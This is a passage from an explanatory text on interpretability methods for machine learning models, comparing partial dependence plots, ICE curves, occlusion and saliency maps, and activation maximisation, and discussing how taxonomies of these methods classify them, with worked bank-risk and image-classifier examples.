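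A pixel's position has a more consistent meaning when the images are aligned. *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* (2023) averages a gradient-based measure of pixel importance over 100 generated faces. The average lines up with facial features because the eyes and mouth are in the same place in every image. In such a dataset, an analyst could sensibly compute the partial dependence on the brightness of the area around the eyes, though a single pixel would still be too small to matter much. Wexler and colleagues' software does not draw partial dependence plots for images, but users can replace an image and compare the predictions.

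### What to vary instead

It is more useful to vary something that has a meaning in every image, and the simplest choice is whether a region is visible. In occlusion mapping, which the TOPBOTS tutorial demonstrates on a skin cancer classifier, the analyst covers part of an image with a grey square and records how the prediction changes. Moving the square across the image produces a map for that image. To average over many photographs, the analyst has to cover the same kind of thing in each, such as the background, rather than the same coordinates.

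*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* argues that a partly covered image is a valid input, since real objects often block each other. This is reasonable for a classifier that must work in cluttered scenes. However, real objects rarely look like a uniform grey square, so some of the change may be a response to the square itself. Repeating the test with a blurred patch or a piece of another photograph would help separate this response from the effect of hiding part of the image.

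An analyst can also vary a measured attribute such as size. *SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto plain backgrounds at sizes from 1% to 100% of the image area. For each size, it averaged a classifier's accuracy over many combinations of object and background. Partial dependence follows the same steps but averages the prediction instead of accuracy. The paper compared two versions of ResNet-50 that use different methods, GroupNorm and BatchNorm, to rescale activations inside the network, and found a difference that a single accuracy score would have hidden. The GroupNorm version was more accurate on small objects, while the BatchNorm version was more accurate on objects that filled at least 40% of the image.

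They did the same for location, using a grid of 21 by 21 positions, which is equivalent to a two-input plot. Photographers tend to put objects in the middle, so the values near the edges are for images that are rare in many datasets. Unusual combinations like these are a familiar problem, but here testing them is part of the purpose, because a camera on a car will see objects near the edge of its view.

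Attributes that cannot be changed by cutting and pasting require an image generator. *DEPICT* (Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues, 2024) uses captions that list what each image contains. It shuffles one item, such as the presence of a chair, among the captions, generates new images from them, and measures how much worse the classifier performs. On 100 artificial classifiers whose true reliance on each shape was known, its scores correlated with the true values at 0.92, compared with 0.73 for LIME and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. The images in this test contained only simple coloured shapes, which are easy to generate. The same set-up could also produce a partial dependence by averaging the classifier's predictions first with a chair in every caption and then with a chair in none.

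The result depends on the quality of the generated images. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) states the assumption that one concept can change while all others stay the same. A generator may violate this assumption, for instance by adding a table whenever it adds a chair. Jabbour and colleagues therefore use a separate classifier to check that only the intended concept changed. They also check that the model under study performs about as well on generated images as on real ones.

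An image editor with a slider could produce the grid for an attribute that varies by degrees, such as a person's apparent age. *SliderEdit++* (2026) found that such sliders often jump from one appearance to another. A sudden step in the resulting curve might come from the editor rather than the classifier, so the analyst should look at the edited images before interpreting it.

It can be hard to know which attribute to vary. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) uses a language model to propose attributes and test them by generating and editing images. The system found that the image model CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. An analyst could follow up the second finding by comparing average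 detection scores for the same pedestrians with and without a crosswalk.

Some image data come as a table of strongly related measurements. In *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models*, Brenning (2021) studies a model that classifies land cover from 46 remote-sensing features. He combines related features, for example with principal component analysis, and draws partial dependence plots along the combinations. Varying many features together avoids some of the unrealistic cases that come from varying one alone, but the analyst has to be able to say what each combination means.

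### A model without layers

All these ways of varying an image use only predictions, so they would work equally well on a random forest, but layer visualisation would not work. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, which only compare inputs with thresholds. It has no layers that pass activations to one another, so there are no filters or activation maps to draw, and gradient ascent fails as it does for a single tree. An analyst can still inspect a forest's splits, but this requires different methods.

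Partial dependence can be computed for a decision tree in the same way as for a network. A tree that splits both inputs at −0.5 and 0.5 has nine end points, and we can assign them the nine predictions of network A. At −1, 0 and 1, the tree's ICE curves and partial dependence are identical to those of networks A and B, although between those values its ICE curves move in steps instead of straight lines. *Random forest versus logistic regression* applies the method to both kinds of model on the same simulated datasets, so that a reader can directly compare the shapes they learned.

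## Classifying the two methods and choosing between them

Writers use labels such as "global" and "model-agnostic" in different ways, so it is safer to classify an interpretation method by asking three questions about it:

1. What does it have to read: predictions, gradients, or internal parts such as activations, weights and splits?
2. Which inputs does its result cover: one input, a region, a dataset, or all possible inputs?
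3. Which part of the model does it describe: the output, a layer or a unit?

The first answer determines whether the method is model-agnostic, and the second whether it is local or global. The third has no standard pair of labels, although *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists the "object of explanation" as a separate aspect.

| Method | What it reads | Which inputs it covers | What it describes |
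|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence plot | Predictions | A dataset | Output |
| ICE curve | Predictions | One row, with one input varied | Output |
| ALE | Predictions | A dataset | Output |
| Permutation importance | Predictions and true outcomes | A dataset | Error of the output |
| LIME | Predictions | One input and its surroundings | Output |
| Shapley values | Predictions | One input, compared with a dataset | Output |
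| Saliency map | Gradients | One input | Output, usually a class score |
| Activation map for one image | Activations | One input | Channel |
| Activation maximisation of a unit | Gradients | All possible inputs | Unit |
| Activation maximisation of a layer | Gradients | All possible inputs, or those near a starting photograph | Layer |
| Activation maximisation of a class score | Gradients | All possible inputs | Output |
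| Network Dissection | Activations and concept labels | A labelled dataset | Unit |
| Gini importance in a forest | Splits | The training data | All the trees together |

A saliency map shows how strongly a class score reacts to small changes in each pixel. The TOPBOTS tutorial computes the gradient of the score with respect to the image and keeps the largest absolute value across each pixel's three colour channels. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known version of Shapley values, which come from game theory.

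Activation maximisation aims to search all possible inputs. In practice, gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, and most remedies for noise steer the search towards images that look natural.

### Two meanings of "local"

A local method usually explains one prediction. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, define the scale from local to global by the range of inputs an explanation covers, and call explanations for a group of similar inputs "semi-local". They classify LIME and gradients as local, and Network Dissection and pictures of what a hidden neuron responds to as global.

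The TOPBOTS tutorial calls a technique local if it examines a small part of the network, such as a single filter, and global if it shows whole layers or how the weights are distributed across the network. The two meanings are independent, as this table shows.

| | A small part of the network | A whole layer, the whole network or its output |
|---|---|---|
| One input | Activation map of one channel for one photograph | Activations of every layer for one photograph; saliency map; ICE curve |
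| A dataset or all possible inputs | Feature visualisation of a channel; Network Dissection | DeepDream from random noise; partial dependence plot |

The feature visualisation of a channel is global in the usual sense because it does not concern any particular photograph, but local in the tutorial's sense because a channel is a small part of the network. The activations of every layer in response to one photograph are local in the usual sense because they concern only that photograph, but global in the tutorial's sense because they cover the whole network.

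The tutorial's distinction is useful, but it belongs to the third question. Confusing the two meanings of "local" can have practical consequences. If a hospital asks for "local explanations" because it wants to know why a scan was classified as cancer, pictures of individual filters will not help. Writing "for this scan" or "for this channel" avoids the ambiguity. "Local" has another meaning in "accumulated local effects" (ALE), a global method, where it refers to small changes within an interval.

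*Methods Overview* divides only model-agnostic methods into local and global. Molnar sorts the methods for neural networks by what they show, such as which features the network learned or how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. This avoids labelling feature visualisation as local or global, but model-specific methods can also be local, like a saliency map for one image, or global, like Gini importance, which covers the whole training set. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, criticises taxonomies that have no place for local explanations among model-specific methods, since gradient-based methods often explain a single output.

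### An average over data and an extreme over possible inputs

Partial dependence plots and feature visualisations are both global methods, but a partial dependence plot shows an average over the rows of a dataset, while a feature visualisation shows the input with the highest activation that the search could find. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) counts activation maximisation among the global methods and correctly says that such methods are of limited value for explaining one prediction. Its reason, that they represent average behaviour, applies only to partial dependence plots, because an input that maximises a unit is one of the least typical inputs the unit could receive.

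Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for 999 photographs and 50 for one more. The average is about 1.05, which barely reflects the exceptional photograph, while the maximum doesn't reflect the other 999 at all. An engineer needs the average to learn how an alarm system behaves on an ordinary day, and the maximum to find what might set off a false alarm.

An analyst can calculate the standard error of a partial dependence average from the spread of the ICE curves. In layer visualisation, the highest activation found is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Trying more starting points may raise it, but there is no standard formula for how far it still is below the maximum.

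Neither method meets the stricter definition of "global" in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), which describes a global explanation as complete and valid for any instance. In the bank example, the partial dependence at an income of 20 is 0.33, a risk that the tree does not predict for anyone. A picture of the maximum is exactly right for only one input. But a complete explanation of a large model might not be much use, because people can grasp only a limited amount of information at once, as *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023) points out.

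### What both methods ask of the model

Both methods run the model on inputs unlike the data. Partial dependence does this as a side effect of overwriting a column, which creates unusual combinations of values, though most of the altered rows remain plausible if the inputs are nearly independent. Activation maximisation searches for an input that strongly activates part of the network, so it usually ends far from any real photograph. In both cases, the result can depend on model behaviour that never matters in everyday use.

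The bank's tree shows how large this effect can be. Suppose someone changes the predicted risk for customers with an income of at least 30 and a debt of at least 10 from 0.1 to 0.8. None of the six customers has that combination, so all their predictions stay the same. But the partial dependence at an income of 60 rises from 0.1 to

(2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1) / 6 = 0.33

which is also its value at an income of 20. The plot is now flat. The ICE curves reveal the change, because two of them rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and four fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The two rising curves have no dots at high incomes, so a reader can see that the rise does not come from real customers.

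Geirhos and colleagues similarly manipulated feature visualisations. They added a small circuit to Inception V1, containing a classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthesised pictures with 99.49% accuracy. When the network receives a photograph, the altered unit responds to feathers, as the original did. During activation maximisation, the circuit switches to a unit that responds to donuts, so the visualisation shows a donut. They used such circuits to make the visualisation of every class unit show a different class, which reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Such tampering is probably rare.

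### Borderline cases

#### Partial dependence computed from a tree's splits

The ordinary partial dependence calculation is model-agnostic, but Friedman's shortcut for decision trees is not, because it uses the trees' splits. FastPD, a faster exact algorithm for trees, is not model-agnostic either. The two algorithms differ in whether they can give different results for two models that make the same prediction for every possible input. If a method can, its result depends on how the models work inside.

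The shortcut gave 0.47 for one tree and 0.33 for another with identical predictions. FastPD would give 0.33 for both, because it reads the tree only to calculate the ordinary average faster. *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) defines a method as model-specific if it depends on the model's architecture or parameters. This does not quite settle how to classify FastPD, because its procedure depends on them but its result does not.

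A basic saliency map also passes this test, because networks that agree on every input have the same gradients with respect to the input, wherever those gradients exist. But the map is model-specific as the term is used here, because computing it normally requires access to the gradients. Feature visualisations of hidden units fail the test, since networks with the same predictions can have different hidden units.

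An analyst can use the first question to find out which methods are possible with the available access. The test with identical predictions is more useful for comparing models because it shows whether a difference between two results must come from a difference in predictions.

#### A partial dependence plot of a hidden unit

Partial dependence normally averages the model's output, but it can also average the activation of a hidden unit. For the unit R(x₁ + x₂) in network A, the average activation over the nine rows is 0 at x₁ = −1, 0.33 at x₁ = 0 and 1 at x₁ = 1. These averages show how the unit's response changes as x₁ rises. Activation maximisation instead finds the input where the unit responds most, which is the corner (1, 1), with an activation of 2.

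This plot is model-specific because it uses an activation, and the label should reflect the analyst's need for access to the hidden layer. It is also fair to describe the network up to that layer as a model with the activation as its prediction, which would make the plot model-agnostic. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that many methods for explaining a single prediction can easily be adapted to explain a hidden neuron.

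For an image network, the plot could show a channel's average activation as the size of an object changes. If a channel's feature visualisation looks like a dog, the plot would show whether the channel still responds to small dogs.

#### Maximising a class score without gradients

A class score is part of the model's output, so an analyst can search for its maximum using only predictions. For example, the analyst can make random changes to an image and keep those that raise the score. This kind of search also works on a decision tree, where gradient ascent fails. For the bank's tree, it would find a highest risk of 0.6 for any income below 30 and debt of 10 or more. Used this way, the method is model-agnostic, and it is still global because it looks for an extreme over all possible inputs. But it describes only the output, so it cannot replace the visualisation of a hidden layer.

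The main obstacle is the cost. Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation*, approximate the gradient for one input from two predictions, one with the input slightly higher and one with it slightly lower:

∂f̂/∂xⱼ ≈ [f̂(xⱼ + h) − f̂(xⱼ − h)] / 2h

where h is a small number and the other inputs stay the same. The cat and dog classifier has 97,200 inputs, so a single gradient would take 194,400 predictions. A search with 2,560 steps would take almost 500 million. With access to the network, software can calculate each gradient in one pass forwards and one backwards. Random search avoids estimating the full gradient, but it still needs many attempts to find good changes among so many pixels.

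#### Plots for subgroups

If the bank draws separate curves for its two customers with high debt and its four with low debt, the first curve falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and the second from 0.2 to 0.1. Each curve covers only part of the data, so neither "local" nor "global" fits well. Molnar calls such plots regional, and Zhang and colleagues' term "semi-local" would fit too. *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* counts explanations for a group of inputs as local. Sokol, in *Partial Dependence (PD)*, calls partial dependence global for each dataset and adds that it "generalises to cohort", meaning a subgroup.

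No natural boundary separates these cases, because a group can shrink to a single row, and the partial dependence plot for a single row is an ICE curve. Stating which rows the average includes is more informative than choosing a label.

### The four steps of model-agnostic methods

Scholbeck and colleagues argue that model-agnostic methods all follow the same four steps: sampling, intervention (changing the data), prediction and aggregation (SIPA). The methods differ mainly in the intervention and aggregation steps.

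| Method | Intervention | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Set an input to each grid value in every row | Average the predictions at each value |
| ICE | Set an input to each grid value in one row | None; the predictions form the curve |
| ALE | Move each row's input to both ends of its interval | Average the changes in each interval and add them up |
| Permutation importance | Shuffle one input across the rows | Compute the error and subtract the original error |
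| Shapley values | Fix some inputs at the case's values and take the others from the data | Average the effect of fixing one more input, over all combinations |
| LIME | Create variations of one case | Fit a simple model to the predictions, with more weight on close variations |

This account helps an analyst find the source of a problem. Correlated inputs cause problems in the intervention step, so permutation importance and Shapley values can suffer from the same impossible combinations of inputs as partial dependence. Opposite effects cancel in the aggregation step, so ICE curves, which skip that step, avoid the problem.

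A method's original purpose is a poor guide to whether it is model-specific or model-agnostic. According to Scholbeck and colleagues, permutation importance began as a tool for random forests, and others later described it as model-agnostic. The later description fits because the shuffling never depended on the trees. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) makes the general point that a method that only queries a model can interpret any model, even if its inventors presented it for one type.

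Activation maximisation does not fit the scheme well. It needs no sample of data, it uses a gradient to choose each change, and it keeps the final image instead of combining results. The search without gradients fits better, if keeping the highest score counts as aggregation. But Scholbeck and colleagues already stretch the term "aggregation" by applying it to the training of LIME's simple model, and if the term is broad enough, almost any procedure would fit. Molnar, who co-wrote the paper, says more cautiously in a thesis on interpretation methods that "most" model-agnostic methods work this way.

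### Whether the categories are worth keeping

In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2021) examined ten classification schemes and found that every one was redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appeared in more than one scheme, and four of them were classified differently from one scheme to another. Speith found similar contradictions in a review of eleven papers. For example, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both divide a network's prediction among its inputs, but one paper classified only DeepLIFT as based on small changes to the input, while another classified only integrated gradients that way.

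Søgaard also objects to the distinction between model-specific and model-agnostic methods, because the leading models keep changing. If a method works on every model in use today but not on every possible model, it is unclear which label it should get. This is a good argument against defining the labels by a list of models, but a weaker one against defining them by what information the method needs from the model. Under the second definition, a method that needs gradients would remain model-specific even if every popular model provided them.

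Søgaard keeps the distinction between local and global methods, but defines a method as global if any step fits parameters to a sample by minimising an objective, and as local otherwise. Surprisingly, this would make partial dependence a local method whose results the analyst averages, because it fits no parameters. LIME does fit a small model, yet Søgaard lists it as local. Activation maximisation has no obvious place, because it optimises an image but needs no sample.

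However, Søgaard uses the definition to separate methods that fit an approximation of the model, which may be inaccurate, from methods that only read off quantities, which people can misinterpret but which cannot be inaccurate in the same way. This difference is important, but the words "local" and "global" do not convey it to most readers.

*Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* criticises existing taxonomies for relying mainly on subjective preferences. This is partly true, since a classification depends on its purpose. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* sorts methods by the problem they solve, and puts partial dependence plots and methods that examine the activations of neurons in a class called "inspection", because they help people study a model without replacing it with a readable one. The grouping is reasonable, but it would not help someone choose a method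 without access to the network.

Access to a model limits the choice of method, because nobody can draw a hidden layer's activation map from predictions alone. The scope of a result matters just as much, because an average over all customers can be wrong about any one of them. Both distinctions are therefore worth keeping, as long as people do not expect every method to fit into one category. Speith similarly recommends allowing a method to belong to several categories, and proposes a searchable database and a decision tree to help people choose.

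Søgaard also sees benefits in a consistent taxonomy, such as drawing attention to options nobody has considered. The three questions can also reveal such options. One is to combine the average from a partial dependence plot with the unit from a layer visualisation, which gives a plot of a hidden unit's activation.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the model and on who needs the explanation. Speith describes a proposal by Langer and colleagues that links methods to the people who use them. Someone affected by a decision probably wants a local explanation, while a regulator who wants to reduce discrimination in general needs a global one. Developers may be more interested in the model's internal parts.

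#### Tabular data

Partial dependence plots with ICE curves are a good starting point for tabular data, whether the model is a neural network or a forest, because columns such as age or income mean something on their own. If the columns are strongly correlated, the analyst should add ALE curves. Visualising a network's hidden units is worthwhile mainly when the analyst wants to know how the network represents a pattern, such as an interaction visible in the ICE curves.

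The number of partial dependence plots can become a problem. The heart disease data has 13 features, which means 13 plots for single inputs and 78 for pairs. In a thesis on global interpretation methods, Herbinger names two major limitations of these methods, which are that their output can be too extensive for people to understand and that averages can mislead. Permutation importance can help decide which inputs to plot first. It measures errors row by row, so it can detect an input whose effects cancel out in the partial dependence plot. But like partial dependence, it can create impossible combinations of input values, so a low rank is not a reason to ignore an input that experts consider important.

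#### Comparing different models

To compare a random forest with a neural network, an analyst needs an interpretation method that works on both. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) argues for separating explanations from models, and comparison is one of the clearest benefits. In an example from *Methods Overview*, an analyst replaces one model with another and can still use partial dependence plots. An analyst who interprets a linear regression by its coefficients needs a different method after switching to a set of rules.

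Two partial dependence curves can be compared fairly only if they use the same rows, grid values and output scale. The analyst should also compare the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which can differ even when their averages agree. Layer visualisations are much harder to compare, even between two training runs of the same network.

Models with similar accuracy often have different interpretations. Molnar calls this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film that tells four incompatible versions of a murder. If two equally accurate models have different curves, the analyst should report both, unless other evidence favours one model.

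#### Access to predictions only

An analyst who can only send inputs to a vendor's service can still use partial dependence, ICE, ALE, LIME and Shapley values. Permutation importance also works if the analyst knows the true outcomes. The number of queries may matter if the vendor charges for each one. If the service returns only a class label instead of a probability, Sokol suggests counting how many rows receive each label at each grid value and plotting the counts or proportions.

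Layer visualisation is not possible with this kind of access. The analyst could train a substitute network to copy the vendor's predictions and visualise its layers, but the pictures would show the substitute's hidden units. The vendor's model might have very different ones, or none at all.

#### Debugging an image network

Layer visualisation is most useful here, together with methods that test what it suggests. The TOPBOTS tutorial retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army trained in the 1960s to recognise tanks. The network did well during development but badly on new photographs. The researchers then noticed that the sky was darker in one of the two sets of training images, and that the network had learned to judge its brightness.

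An engineer with such a network could start by making saliency or occlusion maps for the photographs it gets wrong. The maps might highlight the sky, but they could also miss it, because the brightness of a whole sky is spread over thousands of pixels, each with a small effect. The engineer could then look at the channels that are most active for these photographs, using both synthesised pictures and real examples from several levels of activation. A channel that responds to large bright areas would be a reason for suspicion.

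To test the suspicion, the engineer can lighten and darken the sky in every photograph by the same steps and average the score for "tank" at each step. Plotting these averages gives a partial dependence plot for sky brightness. If the score changes substantially while the tanks stay the same, the network is relying on the sky. Starting with feature visualisation and then testing with partial dependence fits Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use feature visualisations for exploring and not for confirming.

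The tutorial mentions a simpler fault, in which software misreads an image's metadata and the photograph enters the network sideways. Looking at the exact image that reaches the first layer is a quicker way to check for this than visualising later layers. For problems during training, the tutorial recommends histograms of each layer's weights, which can show whether a layer is learning.

#### Explaining one decision

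Neither a partial dependence plot nor a feature visualisation is the right tool for explaining a single decision. For example, the first customer in the bank's data has an income of 20, a debt of 15 and a predicted risk of 0.6. The partial dependence at that income is 0.33, which is an average over customers with other debts.

The ICE curve for income shows that this customer's predicted risk would be 0.1 with the same debt and an income of at least 30. A similar curve for debt shows that the predicted risk would be 0.2 with a debt below 10.

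Shapley values explain why the customer's prediction differs from the average of 0.28. Scholbeck and colleagues show that these values can be calculated from partial dependences. Fixing the income at 20 raises the average prediction to 0.33, and fixing the debt at 15 raises it to 0.35. Fixing both gives the customer's prediction of 0.6.

| Order | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
|---|---|---|
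| Income first | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Debt first | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The two Shapley values add up to 0.32, the difference between 0.6 and 0.28. Debt has the slightly larger value, although the ICE curves show that changing income could lower the prediction more. Both results are correct. A customer who wants to know what would have changed the prediction needs the ICE curves, while Shapley values suit someone who wants to know what sets this customer apart from the others.

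For a photograph, a saliency or occlusion map plays a similar role by showing which areas affected the score. A synthesised picture of the class cannot show this because it is the same for every photograph.
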